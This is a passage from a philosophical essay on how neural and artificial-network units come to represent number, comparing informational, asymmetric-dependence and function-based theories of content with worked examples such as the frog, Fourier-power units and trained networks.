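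Redundancy is a problem for Usher's inequality between states. Number-selective cells come in large groups with similar preferences, and four dots will be slightly more probable given the firing of one cell than of any other, so only that cell would represent four. Treating the group as a single state solves the problem within a group but not between two brain regions that both track number. Artiga and Sebastián describe visual and auditory networks that track the same moving object, and point out that under the inequality only one of them could represent its path. They also consider allowing near-ties, but then a state with two meanings can't be distinguished from a state with one meaning that is regularly triggered by a particular wrong stimulus.

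Artiga and Sebastián's strongest case of regular error involves droneflies, harmless insects that look like honeybees. If droneflies trigger a predator's avoidance as reliably as bees do, and are more common, most occurrences of the predator's state are false alarms. The two insects tie under Usher's inequality, and if the droneflies looked slightly more typical than the bees, the state would represent droneflies. It would then be hard to explain why the predator avoids a harmless meal. Artiga and Sebastián also complain that such theories let someone change an animal's mental content by killing bees. That complaint applies more clearly to average mutual information, which varies with how common each insect is, than to Usher's comparison, which uses only the probability of the response to each insect.

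They also object that information is everywhere. A screen draws more current when it shows more identical white dots, so the current carries information about their number, but nobody thinks the current represents anything. A theory that ranks candidate contents does not explain which states have content at all.

### The bias towards proximal features

In the worked example, choosing the strongest dependence picked area over number because the unit responded to area. This rule also tends to pick properties of the image over properties of the scene, because the image is causally closer to the unit. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, observes that a dog causes a "dog" state, but so do the photons that strike the retina on the way, and asks which of these causes the state represents. The rule picks a cause too close to the sensor.

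Suppose number affects a unit only by way of some image feature F, so that once F has a certain value, the number of dots makes no further difference to the response. Then I(R; N | F) = 0, where N is number. We can add up the information that the response carries about N and F together in either order:

I(R; F) + I(R; N | F) = I(R; N) + I(R; F | N)

The second term on the left is zero, so

I(R; N) = I(R; F) − I(R; F | N)

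Because mutual information is never negative, the unit cannot carry more information about number than about F. This is the data-processing inequality, and the worked example satisfies it, since 0.53 = 1 − 0.47.

The argument works only for a feature that accounts for all of number's effect on the unit. Total area does not if the unit distinguishes two dots from four when both displays cover the same area. But the complete retinal image always does, provided the animal perceives the dots only by sight. The unit therefore carries at most as much information about number as about the image. The two amounts are equal only if different images of the same number never change the unit's response, so any remaining sensitivity to size, spacing or contrast means the unit carries more information about the image. Size or spacing influenced most of the adults whom Testolin and colleagues tested, and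 there is little reason to expect a single cell to be less affected.

Artiga and Sebastián reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. They argue that activity in a brain region that responds to faces will depend more closely on earlier activity in the thalamus than on faces. Even if we exclude other brain states, the region's activity will depend at least as closely on the presence of things that look like faces as on the presence of faces.

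The further conditions in Eliasmith's theory do not remove this bias. He requires the referent to be a cause, and he understands causation as a transfer of energy. This excludes coincidences, such as a clock striking twelve in one city when someone in another goes to lunch. But light at the retina transfers energy to the receptors more directly than the dots do.

Eliasmith excludes whatever falls under the computational description, because a neuron's strongest dependence would otherwise usually be on another neuron. For the Fourier unit, this excludes the cells in early visual cortex that respond to contrast, but not the contrast in the image. Artiga and Sebastián point out that the condition doesn't exclude photons either, and add that it also excludes too much, since some brain states represent other states of the brain or body. The condition may also be circular. If computations operate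 on representations, as many people think, we need to know which states are representations before we can give the computational description.

Taking all stimulus conditions into account adds displays in which number and area are not perfectly matched, so the unit no longer has to carry equal information about both. But it still cannot carry more information about number than about a feature that fully accounts for number's effect, because the inequality holds for every mixture of displays.

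Eliasmith's chapter also gives a rule for choosing between variables that are functions of each other. If we can decode both an object's position and the square of its position from the same neurons, he says the neurons represent position, because position belongs to a coherent scientific theory. A rule like this might exclude an arbitrary class of images that no science has a name for, but it would still allow total area and aggregate Fourier power, which are ordinary measurable quantities.

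Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, identifies a state's content with the item that shares the most mutual information with it, but first uses the state's function to narrow the list of candidates. A part's function here is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, whatever the part's history. If the capacity is matching displays by number, this restriction could remove contrast from the list, and the result would then depend mainly on function. Artiga and Sebastián doubt that information adds much to the explanation of content if function has to overrule the strongest correlation whenever a state represents something distant.

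### Several routes to one property

Dretske gave a different reply in his 1986 essay *Misrepresentation*. He had written in 1983 that many sensory inputs can share no physical property except the information they carry. In the essay, he used this idea to explain how a state could be about something distant rather than the stimulus at the sensor.

Suppose an animal can detect a predator by its smell or by its shape, and both trigger the same internal state. Either can trigger the state without the other, so the state indicates neither the smell nor the shape. It indicates the predator, which is what the two routes have in common. One objection is that the state instead indicates "smell or shape", a disjunction of proximal stimuli. Dretske replies that an animal capable of learning can acquire new signs of the predator, such as a sound or the behaviour of other animals. The list of proximal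 causes is therefore not fixed, and the state does not indicate any particular disjunction of them throughout the animal's life. It does indicate the predator throughout, and it misrepresents when one of the signs triggers it in the predator's absence.

This reply does not refute the data-processing inequality. At any moment the animal has a fixed set of receptors and learned associations, and the state carries at least as much information about the total sensory input as about the predator. Dretske avoids this result only by asking what stays constant through learning instead of what the state depends on most strongly now. Usher prefers to use the present dependence. He discusses monkey prefrontal neurons that first responded to cats and, after retraining, to animals with long legs, and he takes their content to have changed with their responses. On that approach, each newly learned sign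 would simply change the disjunction.

Persistent errors are a further difficulty. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning and unchanging natural meaning fails to establish that misrepresentation is possible. If five crowded dots triggered a unit throughout an animal's life, however many new signs of four the animal learned, the condition the unit constantly indicated would be "four or five crowded", and its response to five crowded dots would again not count as an error.

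All of these theories clearly imply that the area unit represents area, not number. In any set of displays that breaks the match between number and area, its response depends more on area. When five dots shrink to cover 400 pixels, it fires at its peak, which is the correct response to that area. There are several ways the unit could represent something more distant than the retinal image without representing number. For example, if it used depth cues to correct for viewing distance, it might represent the dots' area on the screen instead of their area on the retina.

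Number affects the Fourier unit only through power, so the unit can never carry more information about number than about power. The two amounts are nearly equal when contrast is fixed, but the unit carries more information about power when contrast varies. A unit that corrects for the average contrast of the items would track number much better, but number would still affect it only through the corrected power, and on strongest-dependence theories the corrected power would be its content. Dretske's reply doesn't change this result, because number affects the unit by a single route with a fixed formula. Anyone who thinks that the corrected unit represents number by way of power needs a different theory of content.

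Dretske's reply was designed for cases like the cross-format unit. The unit responds to four dots shown together, four dots shown in sequence and four tones, so no single feature of an image explains its firing. A disjunction such as "this much power, or this total duration" remains a rival to number, provided that the unit's response to each feature peaks at the value that goes with four. Recordings from monkeys trained on both dots and tones show that some cells can be activated by more than one route, but not that the list of routes is open to new ones. To show that, an experimenter would have to teach the animal a new format, such as taps on the skin, and find that the same unit came to fire for four taps while keeping its old responses. But if training also made the unit fire for the written numeral 4, which is a single item, the routes would no longer share the presence of four items.

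## Content as asymmetric causal dependence

Fodor based content on how a state's possible causes depend on one another, whereas informational theories base it on how strongly the state depends on each cause. He proposed this in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in *A Theory of Content* (1990), hoping to explain error without relying on what an animal had learned or what its brain had evolved to do.

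Suppose that seeing a horse puts someone into a certain mental state, and that seeing a cow on a dark night sometimes does too. Both animals cause the state, so we need a reason to call only the cow's effect a mistake. Fodor's reason is that cows produce the state only because horses do. The person takes the cow for a horse, and doing so would not produce the state if horses did not. The horses' effect does not depend on the cows' in this way. If the person learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still produce the state even though cows no longer did. The state therefore means "horse", and it is wrong when a cow produces it.

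Fodor calls this relation asymmetric dependence. A depends asymmetrically on B if A would not hold without B but B would hold without A. Lancaster University's course notes *Fodor* give the example of paging, or calling for someone by name. Paging people depends on their having names, but they could have names without anyone paging them.

### Fodor's conditions

In the 1990 version, a state S means X if

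1. it is a law that Xs cause S,
2. Xs have actually caused some occurrences of S, and
3. whenever Ys that are not Xs cause S because they are Ys, the law that Ys cause S depends asymmetrically on the law that Xs cause S.

The first condition comes from earlier informational theories and uses "law" loosely. Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, compares Fodor's laws to those of geology, which hold only if other things are equal. A cell that fails to fire at four dots on some trials can therefore still fall under a law that four dots make it fire.

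The third condition is meant to solve the disjunction problem. In the earlier example, a unit fires for four dots and also for five crowded ones. Suppose it fires for the crowded dots because an earlier stage of vision merges two of them. With sharper vision, the unit would still fire for four dots but no longer for five crowded ones. If the unit stopped responding to the signal that four dots produce, it would also stop responding to the crowded dots, which produce the same signal. The unit therefore means "four" and misrepresents the crowded display.

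Fodor also requires the dependence to hold at a single time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains why with Pavlov's dogs. Food makes a dog salivate, and after training a bell does too. The bell has this effect only because food had it first, but salivation does not mean "food". Fodor's requirement excludes this case because the bell's effect counts as dependent on food's only if breaking the law that food causes salivation would immediately break the law that the bell does, however the dog acquired its response to the bell.

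These conditions are supposed to be sufficient for content, not necessary, so a unit that fails them might still represent number for some other reason. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, are among the critics who argue that Fodor failed to give conditions that are both sufficient and free of any appeal to meaning.

Applying the theory to a single unit also extends it beyond its intended use. Fodor designed it for the basic symbols of a "language of thought", a system of symbols in which he believed thinking takes place, and a neuron that prefers four dots may not be such a symbol. Number itself is less of a problem, because having four dots is a property of a display on a screen and can have effects. Causal theories have more trouble explaining a mental plus sign, because addition is an abstract function and does not cause anything.

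### A unit with one route

Number affects the Fourier unit only by changing the image's aggregate Fourier power. This causal chain has two links, and the table shows the result of breaking each one.

| Where the chain breaks | Does number still affect the unit? | Does power still affect the unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Between number and power | no | yes |
| Between power and the unit | no | no |

For the unit to represent number, the effect of power would have to depend on the effect of number and not the reverse. It would then be possible to remove power's effect and leave number's in place, but neither break does this. Instead, number's effect depends on power's.

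An experimenter can break the link between number and the unit's response by lowering the contrast of displays with more dots. Power is proportional to contrast and rises roughly as the square root of number, so nine dots at two-thirds of the contrast of four dots have about the same power as the four, as do sixteen dots at half the contrast. If every display follows this pattern, the unit's response barely changes with number. The response still changes with power if the experimenter raises or lowers the contrast of any display. On Fodor's conditions, then, the unit appears to represent power.

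The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same structure in a deliberately unrealistic case where dogs can trigger a state only by producing one pattern on the retina. If dogs looked different, they would no longer trigger the state, but the pattern still would, so the state would mean the pattern.

A passage in Fodor's 1990 book complicates this conclusion. He considers a chain in which A causes B and B causes C, and denies that C means B, although A's effect on C depends asymmetrically on B's. His reason is that meaning must be robust, which requires that a state sometimes have causes other than the thing it is about. Every display that makes the Fourier unit fire does so through power, so the unit's response to power is not robust. An electrode could make the unit fire without any change in power, but its effect would not depend on power's, which would violate the third condition.

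On this strict reading the Fourier unit has no content, like the current that a screen draws. The robustness requirement is Fodor's answer to the objection that information is everywhere. Applying it makes little difference here, because the unit does not represent number either way.

The area unit fails in the same way. Shrinking the dots as their number rises breaks the link between number and total area, and the unit's response then varies with area. It is also doubtful that the unit meets the first condition, since total area barely varied with number in Sanford and Halberda's photographs.

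A Fourier unit that corrects for contrast is a harder case, because dimming the dots no longer separates number from the corrected power that drives the unit. If no possible display could separate them, removing the effect of either one on the unit would also remove the effect of the other. The dependence would then be symmetrical, and neither property would satisfy the third condition. Adams and Aizawa raised a similar problem with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. If one of them stopped triggering the thought of jade, so would the other, so the theory cannot assign either mineral as the content. It cannot assign jade either, because breaking the law for either mineral would presumably break the law for jade.

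### The open-ended list

The reversal argument applies to ordinary thoughts as much as to visual neurons, since a horse can affect a person only through light, sound or some other signal. Fodor replies that the effect does not depend on any single signal. Horses look different from the front and from the side, they make noises and leave hoofprints, and people can learn to recognise them by new signs. If one of these signs stopped triggering the mental state, horses would still trigger it through the others. Fodor also denies that the content could be all the signs joined by "or", because that list has no end and he thinks no law connects an open-ended disjunction with the state. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, dispute his reasons for thinking that the theory avoids proximal content.

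This reply requires more than a long list of images that activate the unit. Countless different images make the Fourier unit fire at its peak, but one formula identifies them all, and the unit responds to them because they satisfy it. A law relating Fourier power to the unit's response therefore covers all of these images. Correcting for contrast changes the formula but doesn't add another causal route.

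If the pattern produced by four simultaneous dots stopped affecting the cross-format unit, four dots shown in sequence would still affect it, and so would four tones. The effect of number therefore does not depend on any one of these patterns, so the reversal argument does not apply.

The open-ended list of patterns removes an argument against number, but it does not show that the unit represents number. The third condition also requires the effect of each pattern to depend on the effect of number, and it is hard to see why it would. One click with three echoes can produce the same pattern at the ear as four clicks. Even if four clicks stopped producing that pattern, the click with echoes would still trigger the unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about dogs, which have many appearances and sounds. When several routes lead to the unit, there may be no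 law on which all the others depend, and the theory then gives the unit no content at all.

The list may also be closed. Suppose that a monkey's cell responds only to dots shown together, dots shown in sequence and tones. We can then join the three patterns with "or" into a single proximal condition and substitute it for power in the table. Fodor could answer that the monkey might learn new signs of four. But he also requires the dependence to hold at a single time, and at any one time the set of inputs that would trigger the cell is fixed. He would have to argue that this set is too miscellaneous to appear in a law, regardless of how many signs the animal could later learn. He would need the same argument for an artificial network whose connections no longer change. The network itself is a formula for the pixel arrays that activate each unit, although it may be far too complicated for anyone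 to call it a law.

Peter Schulte proposed another defence of distant content in 2018. He requires a perceptual representation to come from a constancy mechanism, which keeps its output steady while the stimulation of the sensor varies with viewing conditions. He also adds two further conditions. Correcting for contrast looks like a simple constancy mechanism, so this proposal might help a unit with a single route. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that the main requirement narrows Dretske's 1986 proposal and that Schulte gives no argument for doing so.

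### Relearning after the correlation breaks

Suppose that a monkey learns to match displays by number while all the dots have the same contrast, and that one of its cells comes to follow power. The experimenter then varies the contrast but still rewards the monkey for matching by number. At first the cell still follows power, and the monkey makes mistakes. After some weeks, the cell responds to four dots at any contrast. This may seem to show that the cell represented number from the start, since it followed power only as long as power reliably indicated number.

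Here power's effect on the cell depends on number, as the theory requires, but only through learning. On the first day of the new displays, the cell still responds to power even though power no longer correlates with number. Fodor's theory concerns what would happen immediately, so the later change cannot count in favour of the cell representing number. If it did, the bell's history of being paired with food would also count in favour of salivation meaning "food".

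The monkey's capacity to relearn is not specific to number. If the experimenter had rewarded matching by contrast, the same cell might have come to follow contrast. Someone who thinks the cell represents number could reply that the monkey has this capacity now, even if it takes weeks to show, but what the monkey has now is a disposition to follow whatever feature the experimenter rewards.

The requirement is also hard to apply to fast changes. Visual systems adjust to the contrast of what they have recently seen, sometimes within seconds. One could describe this as part of the present mechanism or as a brief period of learning. Fodor's conditions do not determine which description is right, and the content of a unit that corrected its responses in this way might depend on it.

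Robert Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, considers the requirement ad hoc. In his example, a tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews. One girl, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and would not recognise one. Cummins claims that the mental state she forms in training means "mouse", because the purpose of the training is to catch a mouse. She would not respond to shrews in this way if the tribe did not need mice, and she would not respond to mice in this way if she had not practised on shrews. Each response depends on the other, so the theory implies that her state means "shrew or mouse". Restricting the dependence to her present dispositions excludes this history, but it also excludes the tribe's reason for training her, which is Cummins's basis for claiming that her state means "mouse".

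The monkey's training resembles Broomhilda's in that the experimenter wanted it to follow number but trained it on displays where following power worked equally well. Anyone who shares Cummins's judgment about Broomhilda will be inclined to say that the cell represents number. But that judgment relies on the purpose of the training, and Fodor meant to explain content without appealing to such purposes.

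Some theories combine present causes with history. Artiga (2012) describes one by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who intended it to combine Fodor's theory with Dretske's. Prinz requires the thing represented to be an "incipient cause" of the state, one of the things that originally led the state to form. This would explain why someone who learned a concept from horses means horses by it. But it does little to separate number from power, because the displays that first shaped the monkey's cell had both a number of dots and a level of power.

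### Objections and replies

Critics often complain that Fodor never explains why the dependence exists. The state is a neurochemical event, and it is puzzling that foxes can cause it only because dogs can. The natural explanation, that the state means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, uses meaning to explain the dependence, when the dependence is supposed to explain meaning.

Perceptual units allow a better explanation. Five crowded dots trigger the unit because they produce the same signal at an earlier stage of vision as four separate dots do, and we can describe that signal without mentioning meaning. This is a problem for Fodor because it makes the signal the next candidate for the content. The effects of both displays depend on the signal, just as the effect of number on the Fourier unit depends on power.

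Cummins's main objection concerns how to break the laws that connect mice and shrews to a state that is supposed to mean "mouse". Both animals have the same "mousey look", and this look causes the state, so there are three links to break: from mice to the look, from shrews to the look, and from the look to the state.

| Where the chain breaks | Do mice still cause the state? | Do shrews still cause the state? |
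|---|---|---|
| Between mice and the mousey look | no | yes |
| Between shrews and the mousey look | yes | no |
| Between the mousey look and the state | no | no |

Fodor needs it to be true that shrews would stop causing the state if mice did, but that mice would still cause it if shrews stopped. The first holds if the mousey look stops causing the state, and the second holds if shrews stop looking mousey. Cummins points out that these are different kinds of break. Breaking the link between the look and the state removes both animals' effects, whereas changing how one animal looks leaves the other's effect intact. The asymmetry appears only if we use the first kind of break for mice and the second for shrews.

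*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* makes the related criticism that the supposedly basic law can fail while the other laws still hold, because its mechanism has a part that theirs lack. In Cummins's example, that part is the link between mice and the mousey look.

A defender could write both kinds of break into the definition. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against this, but he doubts that a definition with such special rules explains why the state means "mouse". His objection is a serious problem for the claim that the response to five crowded dots is an error, because that claim depends on the same choice of breaks. The objection does not help anyone who thinks the Fourier unit represents number, because every way of removing power's effect on that unit also removes the effect of number.

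Putnam doubts that the theory's counterfactuals have settled truth values. If asked what would happen if cats did not cause people to say "cat", he would ask which situation the questioner had in mind. Fodor's theory requires that cats would still prompt the word even if pictures of cats did not. But pictures might fail to prompt it because most people did not know what cats looked like, and then cats would not prompt those people to say it either. Putnam suggests Fodor could reply that a few specialists would still recognise cats, so cats would sometimes prompt the word.

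Putnam thinks the word "soldier" is a harder case for Fodor's theory. People pretending to be soldiers prompt others to say the word, just as real soldiers do, and we would expect this to continue as long as the word means "soldier". The most plausible situation in which pretenders don't prompt the word is therefore one where it means something else, and then real soldiers wouldn't prompt it either. Fodor might instead imagine people who can infallibly tell soldiers from pretenders, but Putnam considers that situation very remote from ours.

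Neuroscientists can avoid some of this vagueness by saying exactly which link they would cut. For example, "if we varied the contrast so that power stayed constant" is clearer than "if number did not affect the unit." Cummins's question of which link the theory requires them to cut still remains.

Adams and Aizawa's other counterexample is that a drug or an electrode can make a cell fire, and that effect does not depend on any law about dogs or dots. Almost any brain event can have such a cause, so hardly any would meet the third condition. We could restrict the condition to causes that act through the sense organs, which is a physical description and does not presuppose meaning. This restriction would be a minor limitation for a visual neuron but a larger one for Fodor, because he wanted the theory to cover thoughts prompted by other thoughts, such as thinking of horses after remembering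 a western.

### Which experiments bear on the counterfactuals

Control stimulus sets provide evidence about the counterfactuals because they break the links between number and particular features. Varying the contrast does this for an uncorrected Fourier unit, for example. The result is informative only if the feature meant to stay constant did so. For Fourier power, checking this requires calculating the power of each image.

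An experimenter could also silence the early visual signals that track contrast. This should remove the Fourier unit's response to both power and number but leave the cross-format unit's response to tones intact. If a supposed Fourier unit still responded to number in visual displays, number would have to affect it by another visual route, and the reversal argument in its current form would no longer apply to that unit.

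The first few trials with a new format, such as taps on the skin, matter most and should preferably be run without rewards. If the cell fires the first time four taps are presented, it already had the disposition to respond to them. A response that appears only after weeks of training shows that the animal can learn another sign. These two cases are easier to distinguish in an artificial network, where an experimenter can freeze the connections and test thousands of displays without any learning.

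Retraining cannot show what the cell represented beforehand, if we accept Fodor's requirement that the dependence hold at a single time. Recording the cell during retraining might still be useful, because its first responses to the new displays show which property it responded to before retraining could change it.

Some relations between number and stimulus features follow from geometry, so no experiment can break them. An experimenter can alter the relation between number and contrast, but for four identical discs, the squared total perimeter divided by the total area is always 16π. A counterfactual in which identical discs lack this relation describes an impossible display, and it is unclear what would count as evidence for it.

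Experiments also cannot settle the choice between breaks. An experimenter studying the unit that confuses four dots with five crowded ones might sharpen the signal from the crowded display and find that the unit then responded only to four dots. The experimenter might then silence the shared signal and find that the unit responded to neither display. These results would fill in two rows of a table like Cummins's, but a critic could accept both and still ask why Fodor uses the first break to test the effect of five dots and the second to test the effect of four.

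## Content fixed by function and use

Function-based theories appeal to purposes, which Fodor tried to avoid. They hold that what a state represents depends on the job that it, or the mechanism behind it, does in a larger system.

The idea that function fixes content is modeled on biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, since animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped. A heart that can't pump is therefore defective. Likewise, a unit whose function is to indicate four items keeps that function when it fires at five, so its firing can be a mistake. Function might also help us choose between number and a correlated feature, just as it distinguishes pumping from thumping even though the two go together.

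### The frog

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea observes that scientists can agree about what an animal responds to and how it behaves but still disagree about what its internal states represent. The standard philosophical example is the frog. In 1959 Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts described cells in the frog's visual system that fire when something small and dark moves across its view. The frog then snaps its tongue, and its catch is typically a fly.

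*Content is pragmatic* (Egan, 2020) gives three candidates for the content of this firing: "fly", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing". The firing correlates with all three in the frog's normal surroundings, but the table shows that an object can fit one description without fitting all three. Every object in the table is small, dark and moving, so the frog snaps at all of them.

| Object | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
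|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy fly | correct | correct | correct |
| Edible beetle | mistaken | correct | correct |
| Poisonous fly | correct | mistaken | correct |
| Lead pellet | mistaken | mistaken | correct |

The frog does the same thing in every row, so its behaviour does not show which column is right. According to function-based theories, the answer depends on how the frog came to have these cells, but the theories differ on which part of that history matters.

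### Four accounts of the function

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is about how learning uses information. In one of his examples, a thermostat's metal strip bends as the room warms, so its curve indicates the temperature, and an engineer connects it to the furnace for that reason. The strip then has the function of indicating temperature, and it misrepresents the room's temperature if someone warms it with a match. In an animal, learning can take the engineer's place. Suppose a cell's firing indicates four dots, and rewards strengthen the cell's influence on a monkey's hand for that reason. On Dretske's account, the cell's content is then four dots, because learning recruited the cell for indicating them.

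This gives Dretske a better response to the five crowded dots than his 1981 account did. The cell would have fired at them during training, but the monkey got its juice because four dots were present. A critic can object that the cell never strictly indicated four, only "four or five crowded", so indicating four cannot be why learning recruited it. Dretske therefore needs a looser kind of indication, which requires only that four dots were present when the cell fired in training.

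Ruth Millikan, whose first book on the subject appeared in 1984, argues that a unit's content depends on its consumer, the later part of the system that acts on the unit's output. On her account, the unit represents whatever had to be true for past consumers to succeed in the way that explains why they survived. The frog's tongue-snapping mechanism fed earlier frogs only when there was food to catch, so the firing of the cells that trigger it means "food". This would hold even if nine in ten of the small dark things that set off the cells were inedible, because the snaps that caught food would still be the ones that kept the mechanism in existence. Similarly, when a predator avoids both bees and droneflies, its internal state means something like "bee", however many droneflies trigger it, because avoidance protected its ancestors only when the insect could sting.

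Karen Neander instead asks what evolution selected the mechanism that produces the state to respond to. A frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so the content is "small dark moving thing". She worked out a similar case in detail for toads, which have T5-2 cells in a visual area of the midbrain that fire at moving wormlike shapes. Egan points out that these cells don't respond to a fly that doesn't look like a moving worm, but do respond to a wormlike object that isn't food. The content Neander assigns therefore matches what the cells detect. Her account also implies that a toad snapping at a strip of cardboard doesn't misperceive it, and that only the toad's response goes wrong.

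The retinal image could also be an answer to Neander's question, since the cells respond to it too. She replies that evolution selected the response to the image as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse. This matters for the Fourier unit, where number affects the response through Fourier power.

Shea's account relies on what he calls a task function. In the definitions that Egan quotes, an outcome is robust if a system produces it from a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. It is stabilised if producing it has contributed to the evolutionary success of such systems, to learning, or to the survival of the individual organism. A task function is a robust outcome that has been stabilised or that a designer intended. A component represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system, by running some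 algorithm, performs its task function.

The correlation between the frog's cells and small dark things explains how the frog feeds itself only if we add that small dark things are usually nutritious. The correlation between the cells and nutritious flying objects explains it without that addition. Because this second explanation is unmediated, Shea concludes that the cells represent nutritious flying objects. His conclusion is close to Millikan's, but he reaches it by comparing explanations.

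Performing a task well does not require representation. A frog with its brain destroyed can apparently still wipe irritants off several parts of its body. In a reply to reviewers of his book, Shea accepts that this looks like a robust outcome, but says the frog may achieve it with a collection of direct circuits, without using internal states that track distant features of the world.

The same reply also affects how to interpret weak firing at five by a unit that prefers four. Shea allows content to arise from a correlation across a range of states, as when activity rises with a quantity. For tuned units, those states would have to be patterns of activity across several units, because a unit that prefers four may fire at the same rate for three items and for five. Each pattern would then have its own content, and the unit's weak firing at five would be part of a correct representation of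 five.

### More fruit or more food

Suppose an animal feeds by choosing the branch with more fruit. Its visual system has units tuned to different numbers, and the consumer compares their activity for the two branches and sends the animal towards the branch with the higher number. The left branch has four fruits of 30 grams each and the right branch has six of 15 grams each. The animal goes right and gets 90 grams of food instead of 120.

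The recordings would be the same whether the units represent the number of pieces or the amount of food. If they represent number, they represented both branches correctly, and the animal chose badly because it relied on number. If they represent amount, they misrepresented the left branch as having less food.

Millikan's question favours the amount of food as the content. Choosing the branch with more pieces of fruit helped the animal's ancestors only when it held more to eat, so choosing six small fruits over four large ones did not help them. The unit tuned to four would then mean something like "as much food as four ordinary fruits". Shea's rule gives the same result as it did for the frog, because number explains successful feeding only together with the fact that more pieces usually means more food. Neander's account rules out the weight of the fruit, since weight affects the eye only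 through visible features. Number remains a candidate on her account if the units respond to it. Dretske's answer depends on whether the animal learned to choose. If it did, and the fruit on its trees was nearly all one size, the units indicated both number and amount, but the food that rewarded each choice depended on the amount.

Selection for finding food can still produce a mechanism that responds to number. When a fruit is twice as far away, it covers a quarter of the area on the retina, but the number of fruits stays the same. An animal that judges distance poorly might therefore find more food by responding to number than to the area of fruit in its visual image. Control sets could show that the responses of the animal's units didn't depend on area, but the units would still represent food according to two of the four theories.

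### Tasks that only number explains

For a unit to represent number on all the accounts, some outcome has to depend on how many items there are and not on how much of anything there is. Imagine a bird that carries home one seed for each chick, and the seeds are too hard to split. If it has four chicks, four small seeds feed them all, but three large ones leave one hungry. Total weight, area and perimeter do not explain which trips succeed. A unit that makes the bird stop collecting at the right point would represent four on Millikan's account, because its consumer succeeds when there are four seeds. It would also represent four on Shea's, because its correlation with four seeds explains the success without any further correlation.

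Experimenters can create the same dependence with rewards, as in Nieder's matching task, and learning from feedback then stabilises the correct choices. But the reward must actually separate number from its correlates, whatever the experimenter intended.

Lourenco, Aulet and colleagues (2017) report a number task for preschool children in which, on some trials, the array with more items had less total area and smaller items. The children did better than chance on those trials, and the researchers conclude that they used number. The result rules out a simple preference for more area or larger items, but it does not by itself rule out the use of total perimeter, which for identical discs increases with the square root of the product of number and total area. Six discs with 80 per cent of the total area of four still have about 10 per cent more perimeter, and they have less perimeter only when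 their total area is below two-thirds that of the four.

The rewarded display should have more area on about half the trials and less on the other half, so that an animal following area alone would be right about half the time. If the rewarded display always had less area, the animal could learn to choose the smaller area. Each rival feature should be balanced in the same way, including the contrast-based ones.

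Training of this kind would affect the three example units differently. The area unit would be of little use to the consumer, so there would be no reason for learning to strengthen its influence. A Fourier unit that corrects for contrast would be very useful. On informational theories it represents corrected power, and asymmetric dependence gives no reason to favor number either. On a function-based theory it can represent number, because the juice depended on number and the unit used power only to track it. Neander's condition for distant content supports the same conclusion if learning takes the place of evolution. If an odd texture later produced the power that normally goes with four dots when there were five, the unit would be in error.

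The cross-format unit most clearly represents four if the animal has earned rewards for matching dots, sequences and tones. Power does not explain any of the animal's successes with tones, and duration does not explain any of its successes with dots shown together. A unit that responded in the same way but had never contributed to any such choice would not represent four.

The case is harder when a monkey learns only from identical dots, because total area is then proportional to number on every trial. A unit that responds to area can guide choices that earn as much juice as those guided by a unit that responds to number. Suppose that the computer delivering the juice counts the dots. A follower of Dretske or Millikan could say that number earned the juice, so the area unit represents number and errs when the experimenter later shrinks the dots. Now suppose that another laboratory uses the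 same displays but programs its computer to compare total areas. The monkey sees the same images, makes the same choices and receives the same juice, yet by this reasoning its unit represents area. It is hard to believe that a line of code that made no difference to the monkey's experience could settle what its neurons represent. It seems more sensible to say that such training leaves the content undetermined between number and area, but this means giving up the hope that function can always separate correlated properties.

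### The same unit in three networks

The role of history is easy to see in artificial networks because an experimenter knows all of it. Suppose three image-processing networks have the same layout, and each contains a number-selective unit with exactly the same tuning curve, peaking at four. One network has random weights, another has learned to name the main object in a photograph, and the third has learned to report the number of items in displays that break the usual correlations between number and other stimulus features.

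| Account | Random weights | Object recognition | Reporting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | no content, as nothing recruited the unit | what it indicated that helped with naming | four |
| Millikan | no content, as no consumer has succeeded | what must hold for later layers to name correctly | four |
| Neander | no content, as nothing selected its response | the visual feature that training selected it to respond to | four, if the unit responds to number |
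| Shea | no content, as there is no task function | the condition that explains correct naming | four |

These verdicts depend on treating training as a form of selection or learning. A training algorithm changes each weight in whatever direction reduces the network's errors. This process fits Shea's learning with feedback well, but it fits Neander's account less directly because she was writing about evolved sensory systems.

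Number is usually irrelevant to success in the object-recognition network, because a photograph of four dogs has the same correct label as a photograph of one. The unit may help by responding to a repeated texture, or it may not help with naming at all and have its tuning only because of the network's layout. But number could matter for some objects. A unit that responds to the number of wheels would help the network tell bicycles from tricycles, and its content might then include number. We would have to find out which images the unit helps the network name, because its tuning curve for dots does not show this.

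A researcher can also change whether a unit in the random network represents number without changing the unit's weights or tuning. If someone trains a classifier to compare numbers from the network's activity, as Testolin and colleagues did with their networks, and keeps the combined system, that system has a task, and the units that the classifier relies on have a consumer. On Shea's account, those units can then represent number. They do so as parts of the combined system, so the classifier's success is poor evidence that the original network represented anything.

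In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply a theory of this kind to language models. They argue that some models, especially those adjusted with human feedback, have the causal and historical relations to the world that intrinsic meaning requires. They also argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for those relations. If they are right, showing a network many pictures of four things would not by itself make one of its units mean "four".

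### Systems without a history

Some people will think the conclusion about random networks is mistaken. If two units respond identically and feed identical later layers, it seems arbitrary to say that one represents four and the other represents nothing.

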